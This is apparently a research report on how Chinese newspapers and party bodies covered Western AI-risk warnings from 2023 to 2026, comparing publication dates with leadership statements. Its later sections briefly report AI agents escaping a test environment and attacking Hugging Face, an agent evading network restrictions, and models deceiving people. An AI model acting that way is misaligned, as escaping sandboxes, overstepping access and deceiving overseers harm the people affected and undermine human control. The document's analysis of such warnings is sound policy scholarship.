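Longport's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023), a preview on an investment platform, announced a live stream of the 10 June session on Weibo and WeChat. It advertised "big shots" and an "AI brainpower feast", with Altman's first speech to a Chinese audience as the main attraction and Hinton's talk at the close. Chinese viewers could therefore hear two signatories of the extinction statement at length, even if their newspapers had printed little about it. The preview gives no audience figures.

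The reports covered risk very unevenly. *Global Times* began with Altman's call for international cooperation and his praise for Chinese talent. He said that "China has some of the best AI talent in the world" and that such people were needed to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He predicted that AI might surpass human experts "in nearly every domain" within ten years, and cited the United Nations nuclear watchdog as an example of past international cooperation. The newspaper quoted the extinction sentence in the middle of the article, as background to his speech, and did not explain how AI might cause extinction.

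Altman wanted cooperation "in a verifiable way", and the nuclear watchdog in his example verifies by sending inspectors. An AI equivalent might have to inspect laboratories in Beijing as well as San Francisco. *Global Times* did not spell this out or ask whether China would accept it. It treated his remark that OpenAI would not try to build GPT-5 "anytime soon" as product news, although the pause letter's signatories had wanted to delay such a model.

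The only Chinese expert quoted in the article, Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, came close to accepting the warning. He said large models and major breakthroughs were clearly related to "the life and death of human society". But he saw the United States as the obstacle to joint rules, because some people there were "hyping China threat" and treating AI as a battleground. He also criticised "small courtyards and high walls", a reference to American limits on technology exports. Such limits may well make cooperation harder, but they do not prevent a country from regulating its own laboratories, an option Wang's quoted comments do not address.

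None of the four state-linked pieces published in April on the pause letter had made a geopolitical argument. Wang accepted the danger and complained that the US government was preventing a common response. This let a state newspaper take AI risk seriously and criticise American policy in the same article.

The financial news outlet Wallstreetcn reported Stuart Russell's discussion of safety and alignment with Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi), a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023). Russell argued that ChatGPT and GPT-4 do not really answer questions because they do not understand the world. He was most worried by the seemingly unconstrained competition among technology companies, the race that the pause letter's signatories had wanted to interrupt. Yao thought that people had another problem to solve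 before they considered how to control AI. Wallstreetcn's headline is about machines that may try to change human behaviour, a more specific danger than the one in the extinction statement.

LeCun's talk of 9 June, by contrast, was reported as a technology story. According to PingWest, a Chinese technology site, he told the audience that existing systems are specialised and brittle, make stupid mistakes and react quickly without reasoning or planning. He described a research programme of about ten years to correct this. Pointing to the weaknesses of current systems could reassure people, and academics in *National Business Daily* had used it that way in April. But Russell, who had signed both warnings, also doubted that language models understand anything. He and LeCun disagreed less about what the models of 2023 could do than about whether anyone could safely build their successors.

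### Why the reaction was quieter

The surviving material suggests that the pause letter received much more coverage than the extinction statement, though the searches were uneven and many pages have disappeared. The pause letter led to at least five Chinese translations, a long debate in the Chinese edition of *Global Times*, a full page in *Wenhui Bao* and public replies from company executives. For the extinction statement, the Chinese-language material consists of a news flash, a translated magazine article and blog posts. No Chinese company head seems to have responded to it.

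The companies may have stayed silent about the extinction statement because, unlike the pause letter, it did not ask anyone to stop work. Zhou Hongyi of 360 had replied to the pause letter within a day. Chance also played a part, since the letter appeared during the Boao Forum, where reporters could speak to many executives. But reporters had a similar opportunity at the BAAI conference in June, and *Global Times* used it to ask a researcher about international rules.

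Support from company heads explains which names appeared in the coverage better than it explains how much coverage there was. Altman replaced Musk, who had featured in the March headlines. His signature might have been expected to attract more attention, since the head of the leading developer was endorsing a warning about his own product. Readers had suspected that Musk wanted time to catch up, but this was harder to suspect of Altman, whose company was already ahead. The critics whose views Bove reported suggested a different motive, a wish to divert attention from present harms.

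Repetition probably also reduced the statement's news value. Bove told his readers that this was not the first such letter and summarised the March appeal. The Chinese blogger added a full translation of the pause letter, presumably because the one-sentence statement was too short for a post. However, a new event can also revive a subject, as Hinton's resignation had done for *Wenhui Bao* in May, and three Chinese signatures on a graver warning could have done the same.

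The brevity of the extinction statement may matter more than any of these. The pause letter's four questions, exact limit and list of policies had given Chinese writers something to translate, dispute or reinterpret. The extinction statement had only 22 words, so a reporter needed a person to interview or an event to attend. Altman's speech in Beijing was such an event, and it was an easier story for a Chinese newspaper because he complimented Chinese scientists and called for cooperation between great powers. The extinction statement may also have competed with domestic politics for coverage, because the party leadership made its own statement on AI the same day.

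## Whether the coverage came before or after leadership statements

While the two warnings were in the news, two party bodies led by Xi Jinping each published a line about AI. The Politburo published its line on 28 April 2023, a month after the first reports on the pause letter. The Central National Security Commission, which oversees the party's national security work, met on 30 May, the day of the extinction statement. Some coverage therefore came before these statements and some after. The significance of that order depends partly on how much the leaders had said about the dangers raised in the two warnings.

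### The official texts of April and May

On 11 April China's internet regulator published draft rules for services that generate text, images, audio, video or code. This was a ministry-level act, not a signal from the leadership. The full text, in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), mostly concerns what goes into a model and what comes out. The draft required output to reflect "Socialist Core Values" and banned false information and calls to overturn the socialist system. It made providers responsible for the legality of their training data and required them to check users' real identities. Companies also had to submit a security assessment before opening a service to the public, under existing rules for online services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity". The regulator was therefore most interested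 in a service's influence on the public.

The draft does not mention loss of control or extinction. Its closest provisions are those for stopping a service. If a model produced forbidden content, the provider had to filter it and, within three months, retrain the model to prevent a recurrence. If a provider refused to correct a violation, officials could order it to suspend or end its service and fine it up to 100,000 yuan. Like the ethical norms of 2021, these powers rest on the assumption that people can still stop a system when they decide to. The draft also applied to research and development, but its conditions on training concerned data, labelling and discrimination.

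The Politburo's sentence comes from its quarterly meeting on the economy. In the official English version, Xinhua's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023), the leaders wanted to attach importance to developing artificial general intelligence, encourage innovation and remain "on high alert against risks". The sentence follows a passage on electric cars, charging stations and power grids, in a paragraph about modernising industry. The leaders did not specify these risks, although they specified others at the same meeting, such as those at small banks, insurers and trust companies. Nothing in the text concerns loss of control or extinction. On AI, the leaders mainly called for more work on the kind of system that the pause letter's signatories wanted to delay.

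The phrase "high alert" may partly be the translator's choice. The South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* uses the milder "take risk prevention into account", though it still concludes that the leaders had "gone public with their concerns". *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, Heide's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, also describes a shift in the government's views, but mainly a growing interest in general systems, which earlier plans, including the national AI plan of 2017, had rarely mentioned. Heide's emphasis is closer to that of the original sentence, which has two clauses on development and one on risk.

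People who followed the meeting in English could easily have missed the AI line. Xinhua's short report *Chinese leadership analyzes economic situation, work* (2023), which *China Daily*'s Hong Kong site published at 15:04 on 28 April, covers only the economic recovery. Xinhua's Chinese summary from the same day mentioned AI, according to the South China Morning Post.

The National Security Commission's line is shorter still. In the English readout from China's State Council, it comes in a list of tasks, between maintaining political security and building an early-warning system for national security risks. The commission wanted to "improve security governance of network data and artificial intelligence". The phrase in Xinhua's Chinese text is 提升网络数据人工智能安全治理水平, which has no punctuation between "network", "data" and "artificial intelligence", so it could equally mean the governance of networks,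 data and AI as three separate subjects. It also contains *anquan*, so "safety governance" is a possible translation, but "security" is much more likely because political security comes immediately before it and the body is a security commission.

Earlier in the readout, the commission uses much stronger language, calling for preparation for "worst-case and extreme scenarios" and for "dangerous storms", but that passage is about national security as a whole and does not mention AI. The Christian Science Monitor opened its report on the meeting by saying that the party had "warned of the risks posed by advances in artificial intelligence". That goes further than the readout, which treats AI as something to govern and describes no danger from it. Like the draft rules and the Politburo's sentence, the readout does not mention loss of control or extinction.

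### The dates side by side

The table lists these texts alongside the main articles. It also includes the 2018 Politburo session and Xi's October 2023 governance initiative, because whether the coverage came first depends on which of the two it is compared with.

| Date (2023 unless stated) | Official text | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2018 | Xi tells the Politburo that AI should be "secure, reliable, and controllable" | – |
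| 29 March | – | ChainCatcher, other commercial sites and CGTN report the pause letter |
| 30 March | – | Zhou Hongyi of 360 replies to the letter |
| 3 April | – | *China Daily* runs its unsigned article in favour of a pause |
| 8 April | – | The Chinese edition of *Global Times* debates the letter at length |
| 11 April | The internet regulator publishes its draft rules | – |
| 13 April | – | *Science and Technology Daily* runs Gong's article in English |
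| 28 April | The Politburo calls for general AI and alertness to risk | – |
| 12 May | – | *Wenhui Bao* publishes its feature and its interview with Zeng Yi |
| 30 May, afternoon | The National Security Commission meets | – |
| 30 May, 22:31 | – | ChainCatcher reports the extinction statement |
| 3 June | – | Fortune China publishes its translated article on the statement |
| 10 June | – | *Global Times* quotes the statement in English |
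| October | Xi's initiative calls for AI that "always remains under human control" | – |

### The hour of release on 30 May

Two of these events were so close together that their dates don't show which came first. According to Xinhua's Chinese text, which is datelined 30 May but gives no hour, the commission met that afternoon. The English version from China's State Council is datelined 31 May. However, its page identifier looks like a common type of database key, in which the first eight characters record the time of creation to the second. Those characters decode to 20:17 Beijing time on 30 May. An editor could have created the page before the text was final, so this is only a rough indication that the readout was published, or nearly so, by mid-evening.

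The order in which the two texts became public is unknown, because no source found gives the hour at which the extinction statement appeared. The Center for AI Safety dated its press release 30 May in San Francisco, where that day began at 15:00 Beijing time. ChainCatcher published a news flash on the statement at 22:31. If the site used Beijing time, the statement would have come out between 15:00 and 22:31, a period that includes 20:17. It could also have come out before 15:00, since the centre may have timed its release for readers in New York or London.

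Neither text is likely to have prompted the other. The commission's line on AI is part of a list of tasks for carrying out the decisions of the latest party congress, and the commission adopted two documents at the same meeting that staff must have drafted beforehand. Its members are very unlikely to have added AI to the list because of an American statement that was at most a few hours old. The signatories had signed the statement before its release, so they could not have been responding to the commission's still unpublished readout. The Chinese signatories might have mentioned the statement to officials in advance, but nothing suggests that they did.

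Coverage that followed a leadership statement did not necessarily wait for it. If the State Council's page went up at 20:17, ChainCatcher's flash came about two hours after a leadership statement on AI. But the flash was a cryptocurrency site's summary of an article in *The New York Times*, and its timing is no reason to think the site had waited for Xi.

### Which leadership statement to count from

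Every article on either warning came after the leadership's statements at the 2018 session, but so would anything written in 2023, more than four years later. The older language gave people approved words for both sides of the argument. Supporters of the letter could appeal to the leaders' wish for controllable AI, while opponents could cite what Sheehan describes as a long-standing party phrase, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Zhou Hongyi's best-known sentence in reply to the letter is almost the same. Because he was repeating the party's own argument for development, his reply was very safe for state outlets to print.

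The Politburo's statement on AI of 28 April is the most informative dividing line for coverage of the pause letter, because it was the first leadership signal on AI risk after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The first commercial reports and CGTN's report came 30 days before it, *China Daily*'s article 25 days before, the debate in *Global Times* 20 days before and Gong's article 15 days before. *Wenhui Bao* published its page two weeks after the meeting, and all coverage of the extinction statement came later still. The Politburo said that it wanted general AI and that the technology had risks, but it took no position on a pause, so an editor looking for permission to print Zeng's case for one would not have found it there.

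If only a statement from a security body counts, the cutoff moves to 30 May. All the coverage of the pause letter, including *Wenhui Bao*'s, came before that date, and all the known coverage of the extinction statement came at about the same time or later.

The strictest measure is an explicit leadership warning about loss of control, which is also the closest to what the signatories had in mind. The earliest leadership wording found on the subject is in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi introduced in October 2023. It calls for AI that "always remains under human control", a principle that implies control could fail but does not warn that it will. If this counts as the first leadership signal on loss of control, all the coverage from March to June came before it, the first reports by more than six months and *Wenhui Bao*'s page by at least four.

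This report found no outright warning from China's leaders about loss of control of AI. CSET's summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session mentions AI risks, new laws and risk monitoring, but not loss of control. Such a warning may exist, because the research did not include a systematic search for one after October 2023. A later warning would not change the answer, because the spring 2023 articles would still precede it. Only an explicit warning from before that spring could change it, and the general sentence from 2018 was not one.

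### Whether editors waited for permission

If editors had needed a signal from the leadership, central and party outlets would probably not have covered the pause letter until 28 April, though commercial sites might have taken more risks. Coverage would then probably have grown and used wording closer to the leaders'.

The articles of early April are strong evidence that the newspapers did not take their positions from the Politburo's sentence, which came later and does not support a pause. *Global Times*, a central outlet, published a long debate in Chinese that included domestic supporters of a pause, and *China Daily* had called for one outright five days earlier.

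The date of *Wenhui Bao*'s page fits the permission theory, but little else about it does. Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google at the start of May is enough to explain the timing. Shen Qiusha, listing how governments were reacting to AI, gave the regulator's draft as the Chinese example, not the Politburo's sentence. The feature's conclusion, that development can continue under flexible rules, resembles the leaders' priorities, but executives and academics had argued much the same in late March and April, before the Politburo met.

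The coverage of the extinction statement is even harder to reconcile with the theory. By the evening of 30 May, the Politburo had mentioned AI risk and the National Security Commission had put AI on its list. If such signals made editors more willing to print warnings, the extinction statement should have received at least as much attention as the pause letter. Much less coverage of it survives, although uneven searches and the statement's brevity may partly explain the difference.

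The theory could be extended to say that leadership statements can reduce coverage as well as increase it, but it would then be very hard to test against a list of dates. Editors might have become more careful with foreign warnings about the end of humanity once the security commission had claimed AI as part of its work. This is plausible, since the commission put political security first on the same list. But *Global Times* quoted the extinction sentence eleven days later, and a vice-minister spoke at a Beijing conference whose foreign guests included several signatories.

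A weaker form of the theory is easier to defend. Editors may have needed no new permission because AI was already an established subject of official concern and the letter did not attack the party. In that case they would have printed the early reports without asking anyone, cut or softened a few phrases about propaganda and democracy, and avoided the question of whether Chinese companies should stop. The surviving articles are consistent with this. If so, the leadership's statements of April and May had little effect on whether editors covered the warnings, though they could have influenced how editors covered them.

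### Whether the warnings moved the leadership

The opposite theory is that press reports and expert opinion helped persuade the leaders. If so, the coverage should have come first, the leaders should later have adopted some of its ideas, and those ideas should have had a way to reach them.

Only the timing fits well with the idea that the letter influenced the Politburo's line. The leaders met a month after the letter's release, which was enough time for a summary to reach them. But they adopted neither of the letter's main ideas, a pause and the difficulty of controlling powerful models. Their unspecified reference to risk could have come from the letter, from the regulator's worries about content, or from the party's habit of pairing development with security. The commission's line is no better as evidence, since the internet regulator was already responsible for "security governance".

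The best case for influence on Chinese policy rests on later events, and on the role of experts more than newspapers. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the origins of a Chinese network of AI safety institutions launched in February 2025, using dozens of interviews and several hundred Chinese-language media items and party documents. It argues that the inclusion of prominent Chinese figures in the extinction statement, and in the British AI safety summit of November 2023, "legitimized AI safety as a potential policy priority", though one secondary to economic growth.

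They say academics in China often carry policy ideas to the leadership, and some advise senior party figures directly. Tsinghua University is particularly well placed to do this because it has technical experts, former diplomats and foreign contacts. Among the statement's signatories, Zhang Ya-Qin is a dean at Tsinghua and Zeng sits on the national AI governance committee. Sheehan adds that technology executives dominate the debate in the United States, while Chinese business leaders are less able and less inclined to shape policy in public. If he is right, Zhou's widely reported reply to the pause letter may have mattered less to officials than Zhang's signature, which the domestic press apparently ignored.

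The Carnegie study's account does not depend on press coverage. Scientists can brief officials directly, so the absence of Chinese-language reports naming the signatories does not weaken it. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that journalists influenced the leadership. Its account also cannot explain the leadership statements of April and May, because the Politburo's came a month before the extinction statement and the commission's was almost certainly not influenced by it. Any evidence for the account has to come from what officials did later.

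A few later developments are at least consistent with it. Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister who had spoken at the Beijing conference in June, represented China at the British summit. In July 2024 a plenary meeting of the Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. Sheehan points out that this call appears in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety and the control of biological risks. The extinction statement had compared AI with pandemics fourteen months earlier. The similarity is suggestive, but an official explanation of the meeting's decision mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, and not extreme risks from advanced systems.

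Other evidence suggests the influence was limited. The wording on human control in Xi's initiative closely follows the 2021 norms, a domestic text older than either warning, so the leadership could have taken it from there. Both warnings had also been circulating for weeks when the regulator issued its final binding rules in July 2023. Singer and colleagues report that these rules were still less restrictive than the draft and gave development and security equal emphasis. They attribute the change to a wish for economic growth after the pandemic lockdowns.

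The claim that signing "legitimized" the subject is difficult to test. The scientists may have made the subject acceptable by signing, or they may have felt able to sign because senior officials already regarded it as acceptable. Singer and colleagues trace concern among Chinese scientists back to the late 2010s, which is consistent with either explanation. Singer and colleagues also think the government backed the new network mainly because it wanted a part in international discussions. A government with that motive could use respected signatories as its representatives abroad without having changed its mind about the danger.

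### Whether both reacted to the same events abroad

A simpler explanation is that editors and leaders were responding separately to the same foreign news. Sheehan treats the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 as the event that brought AI safety to prominence in China, and the South China Morning Post connected the Politburo's statement to ChatGPT's popularity. If this explanation is right, official texts and articles should cluster in the same months without following each other closely, and editors and leaders should each write about their own concerns.

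Within about two months of the pause letter's release, the regulator had written rules on content, the Politburo had called for general AI, and the security commission had mentioned AI alongside political security. In the same period, commercial sites wrote about Musk and GPT-5, and *Wenhui Bao* asked how large models might affect jobs and human relationships. Each group seems to have had its own reason to care about ChatGPT. ChatGPT's influence is clearest in the regulator's case, since the regulator turned to chatbots only after ChatGPT had become famous.

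The leadership's calendar also weakens any argument based on the exact order of coverage and statements. The Politburo holds its economic meeting every quarter, so a view formed in March would normally not have appeared in that readout until late April. The commission met on 30 May for the first time in its new term. Newspapers can respond to events within hours, as several did on 29 March. If a leader and an editor had become interested in AI at the same time, the editor's article would nearly always have come out first.

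A common cause is compatible with the other two explanations. ChatGPT could have started the debate, standing rules could have determined which sentences editors left out, and scientists could have influenced official language in the following years. But the common-cause explanation predicts so little about order that almost no sequence of dates could count against it. It also doesn't explain why the extinction statement received less coverage than the pause letter, when both were major foreign news. For March and April, however, it explains the most with the fewest assumptions, because it requires neither an unrecorded instruction nor a leader persuaded by the letter.

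### Deleted articles and unseen instructions

It is safe to say that some state coverage preceded the Politburo's line, because *China Daily* and *Global Times* published articles in early April. Missing pages do not affect this finding, and any article found from late March would strengthen it. The finding that party newspapers began to discuss the letter at length after 28 April is much less secure because it depends on one page in *Wenhui Bao*. A single long article from another city's party newspaper in the first half of April would overturn it.

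Deletions could also distort the comparison between the two warnings. If censors removed more articles about extinction than about a pause, the reaction in June would look quieter than it was. That would remove one of the main objections to the permission theory, but it would also support a different version of the theory, in which officials acted after publication instead of before.

Instructions to the media are a more serious problem, because they could have reached editors before any leader spoke in public. If a propaganda official had told newspapers in late March to report the letter calmly and avoid Chinese companies, the articles would have looked much the same as if editors had acted on their own judgement. The public record would then show coverage before leadership statements, even though direction from the leadership had come first. The mismatched *China Daily* caption and the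 uneven treatment of "democracy" in the translations are slight evidence against detailed instructions, but they do not rule out a general one. A dated instruction about the letter would be far better evidence than anything in the table, but none has turned up.

Even the dates that survive can mislead. The copy of the Politburo's readout on a *China Daily* regional site is dated 4 May, six days after the meeting. A researcher with only that copy would date the leadership's statement to the week of Hinton's resignation and might well conclude that the leaders were reacting to him.

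## How later warnings were reported, from July 2023 to 2026

### The Security Council and Bletchley

On 18 July 2023, seven weeks after the extinction statement, Zeng Yi and China's ambassador Zhang Jun spoke about AI at the United Nations Security Council. *Global Times* published Zeng's speech in English the next day. In the passages MIRI quotes, Zeng said AI might replace people and cause "the extinction of humankind", and that this danger would exist in both the near and distant future. He added that people had not yet given a superintelligence (a system more capable than any human) a practical reason to protect them.

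This was far blunter than his interview in *Wenhui Bao* two months earlier, and a central outlet printed it. But the audience was diplomats and foreign readers, so the speech is weak evidence of what readers in China saw.

Zhang Jun told the Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". He wanted countries to prevent risks beyond human control and to keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". An ambassador's speech carries less weight than a signal from the leadership, but it does state government policy, and Xi's initiative used similar language three months later. Zhang was asking for systems that people can stop, whereas the signatories of the pause letter had asked developers to stop for six months.

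That autumn, just before the British summit at Bletchley Park, several Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, signed a statement warning of an "existential risk to humanity" in the coming decades. They wanted an international regulator, compulsory registration and auditing of advanced systems, and instant shutdown procedures, and they wanted developers to spend 30 per cent of their research budgets on safety. *Chinese scientists acknowledge xrisk & call for international regulatory body*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, excerpts a newspaper report on the statement.

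The only Chinese account found is on the website of Tsinghua AIR, Zhang Ya-Qin's institute. It says Zhang signed a joint statement that October, which is assumed here to be the same one. No Chinese newspaper report was found.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released another appeal. According to Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition*, it called for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do the work safely and controllably. The pause letter had asked for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The new appeal had no time limit and covered only a kind of system that did not yet exist, so a company could sign it and continue training its current models.

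The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), opens with a list of well-known supporters, from Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to the American media figure Steve Bannon. Nobody on that list is from China. None of the Chinese reports we found names a Chinese signatory either, though there may have been some.

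The most important Chinese article is an interview with Zeng, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"; People's Daily, 2026), published on 9 January 2026. It paired him with Peng Fei, one of the paper's commentators, who began by contrasting people's enthusiasm about artificial general intelligence with how they talk about superintelligence. China Daily published an English version on 13 February as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry". The subtitle gives Zeng's conclusion, whereas the Chinese headline only raises the subject.

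The table compares this interview with the one in *Wenhui Bao*. Zeng's words from 2026 come from the English excerpts, so the Chinese text may be longer and differ in tone.

| | *Wenhui Bao*, May 2023 | *People's Daily* and *China Daily*, January and February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet | A Shanghai party newspaper | The party's central newspaper, then an outward-facing one |
| Interviewer | A reporter, on the science page | A commentator, in an opinion column |
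| Appeal discussed | A pause of at least six months above GPT-4 | A ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe |
| Zeng's part in it | Signatory | Not mentioned in the English version |
| Subject | Large models that companies were already building | A future system that surpasses people in every respect |
| Strongest claim | Potential risks could become real within weeks | Small errors in a system's goals could have "catastrophic consequences" |
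| Request | A six-month pause, though he doubted it would be long enough | To "slow down a bit" and build a foundation for safety |
| Official formulas | None in his case for the pause | "A community with a shared future for humanity", coordination of development and safety, Xi's governance initiative |

The later interview appeared in a much more authoritative outlet and described a worse danger, but Zeng asked only for a slower pace, a weaker request than the halt he had wanted in 2023 and far weaker than the ban in the appeal. *China Daily*'s editor also softened the appeal, describing it as a call for a temporary "prohibition", with the last word in quotation marks. The ban could end only if scientists reached a consensus, which might never happen.

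Zeng's distinction between two kinds of AI probably made the subject easier for newspapers to cover. He described artificial general intelligence, whose development the Politburo had endorsed in April 2023, as a tool with "broad application prospects". He defined superintelligence as a "life-like entity" with its own consciousness, whose thoughts people might not understand. A newspaper could therefore publish his warning without questioning the leadership's goal. However, the distinction may be hard to maintain in a laboratory, since a general system that helps design its successor could lead to superintelligence without anyone deciding to build it.

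His argument about control had also changed. In 2023 he had warned that existing AI understands nothing and must not make decisions for people, but now he was worried about a system that understands too much. He thought reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model's behavior, would probably fail with a superintelligence. One likely reason is that people cannot reliably rate work they do not understand. He hoped such a system might develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism itself. This solution depends on his assumption that a superintelligence would be conscious. A very capable system without consciousness might never develop empathy, and people would still have to control it.

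Just before his sentence about slowing down, Zeng said that China emphasises "the coordination of development and safety" and that its initiatives deserve global promotion. The phrase leaves open which goal should give way when they conflict, but in his next sentence Zeng favoured safety, preferring a delay to "quick success". These official formulas make his advice sound like an application of existing policy, although no policy he cited requires a slower pace.

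He also said countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent reckless development "in the absence of rules". Both China and the United States are such countries. In the English excerpts, he named no company and did not say who should slow down first, a question the *Wenhui Bao* interview had also left unanswered.

*China Daily* printed a notice above the excerpts saying that the views "don't necessarily represent" its own. The same notice appears above China Daily's *Humans must retain control of AI's development* (2026), which excerpts a *National Business Daily* interview with Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology. The notice therefore looks routine and doesn't suggest that the editors had particular doubts about Zeng. Neither article is a statement of policy. A party commentator's decision to interview Zeng shows that the party's main newspaper considered his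 views fit to print, but not that it endorsed them.

Zeng's warning about extinction also reached Chinese readers in plain language that year. Zeng, who by then held a chair at Renmin University of China, spoke at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July. The news site Guancha (2026) headlined its report *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* ("Zeng Yi: The risk that AI will replace humans and cause their extinction has always existed"). He had used almost the same sentence at the Security Council. Guancha also quoted him as saying that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI.

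### How Tsinghua publicised the London statement

In April 2026 Zhang Ya-Qin, Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other scientists met at the Royal Society in London for the fifth International Dialogue on AI Safety. They signed a statement on the threat from criminals and terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. Two parts of Tsinghua University publicized this statement, whereas the university does not seem to have announced the extinction statement.

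On 27 May Zhang's institute, 清华大学智能产业研究院, published *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), which has his name and Yao's in the title. It gives a summary, then the whole statement in Chinese and English. A week later Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, where Yao is dean, published a report in English, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

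The subject was easier for a Chinese university to address than a pause, because no government wants terrorists to have such weapons. Even so, the signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on legally binding thresholds of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release. They considered delays especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers cannot recall. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the proposal could have affected Chinese companies directly.

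Both of the university's summaries list protection of infrastructure, stronger safeguards and better evaluation as the statement's priorities, but neither mentions delayed release, the demand closest to a slowdown. Whoever wrote them may simply have chosen the broadest points, and the full text on the Chinese page included the proposal. But a journalist who relied on a summary would have missed it.

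Both summaries mention loss of control, but only at the end, where the signatories had also put it. The signatories wrote that the problems already visible in cybersecurity should serve as a warning about "loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI systems". The Chinese translation keeps this phrase and uses the ordinary word for loss of control, 失控 (*shikong*).

Elsewhere, the translator got two figures wrong. The English has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, but the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Such errors are easy to make because Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand and a hundred million.

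### The calls to slow down in 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees and researchers at American AI companies asked their government to promote international cooperation and "buy time" for safety work, apparently in the letter "Pacing the Frontier". The fullest mainland description found is one sentence in a 14 September article by the global news service of China Media Group, the state broadcaster that includes China Central Television.

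On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more prominent appeal in an essay asking developers to slow the growth of their models' abilities. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. The broadcaster China Media Group responded with *“AI要减速”是美国人的阴谋* (2026), which appeared on the portal China.com under a headline that described the slowdown as an American plot and included a warning to be on guard.

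The article's first page is much more balanced than its headline. It asks whether the companies want to hold back rivals and make it harder for newcomers to enter the market, then cites the American magazine *The Atlantic* for the view that Amodei's warning is not simply a business strategy. It also describes a series of recent accidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The author concludes that AI safety has changed from a future risk into a present difficulty.

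The same page retells the history of the pause letter, reporting that the signatories warned that laboratories were falling into a race while people could not yet understand, predict or control increasingly powerful systems. This is close to the letter's wording, whereas in 2023 *Wenhui Bao* had reported that the signatories mainly feared losing the meaning of human life. The broadcaster named Musk, Steve Wozniak and Bengio but none of the Chinese signatories, and it did not mention the extinction statement.

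*Global Times* had already attacked Amodei's essay on 13 September, the day after its release. *《环球时报》指Anthropic吁放缓AI发展是“冷战剧本”*, in Singapore's 联合早报, relays its argument that the essay was a "Cold War script" full of measures to contain China. *Global Times* accepted that rapid progress had brought safety risks and a danger of loss of control, which it called a problem for all humanity. But it objected that the essay's proposals would exclude China, and that splitting the world's AI industry would make accidents more likely.

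The complaint about containment has a basis in the essay. *AI進化太快恐失控！Anthropic倡減速 OpenAI為安全同意踩煞車*, from the Hong Kong news site 香港01, explains that Amodei wanted the United States to restrict its competitors further and widen its lead over the next three to five years. It could then use that lead to spend more time on safety. A Chinese reader had good reason to see this as a plan to slow China more than America. However, Amodei also proposed worldwide cooperation, starting with common tests before release and a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He suggested an international speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, modelled on US-Soviet arms treaties. These proposals require China's participation, so they do not fit the charge that he wanted to exclude China. His motive also does not settle whether AI was developing too fast for safety researchers.

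None of the state-linked articles of April 2023 had presented a pause as an American attempt to hold China back. The tone had changed by 2026, which may be as much because the appeals had changed as because the Chinese press had. The pause letter named no country, whereas Amodei discussed how the United States should stay ahead. Chinese companies had also become stronger rivals, so it was easier to see an American call for restraint as a commercial move.

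Amodei agreed with some of the Chinese critics of 2023. According to the 香港01 article, he thought the original pause would have achieved little because models were still too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. He compared studying those models to studying bacteria to understand human psychology. Zhou Hongyi had also said it was too early to worry, but he had not said when people should start. Amodei believed it was now time to worry because newer models could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks.

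A more conciliatory commentary in 香港01, *Anthropic聯手OpenAI呼籲放慢AI發展？*, quotes Zhu Youping of the State Information Center, a government research institute. Zhu found "real safety anxiety" in the American appeals, mixed with obvious commercial calculation. He argued that outside audits and tests are expensive, so strict standards might keep small companies out of the market. He preferred China's practice of writing small, quick rules for risks that had already appeared. This is a reasonable way to deal with fake images or misleading chatbots, but, like Liang Zheng's 2023 comparison with cars, it assumes that early failures are survivable.

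Zhu also claimed that China's open models are a safety advantage because outsiders can test them. Outsiders can test them, but the scientists in London had pointed out that nobody can recall an open model after a test finds something dangerous. The commentary concludes that the important question is how innovation and safety can advance together, not whether AI should slow down. 香港01 added a notice that the article reflects its author's opinion, not the site's.

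Coverage continued through the autumn, and "loss of control" became a common phrase in headlines. On 1 October the website of *People's Daily* carried Science and Technology Daily's *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (2026), "Loss-of-control incidents are frequent: does AI need to slow down?" The article opens with OpenAI's decision to stop training its newest model after an agent evaded its network restrictions. The same newspaper had discussed the pause letter in 2023, but in its English edition.

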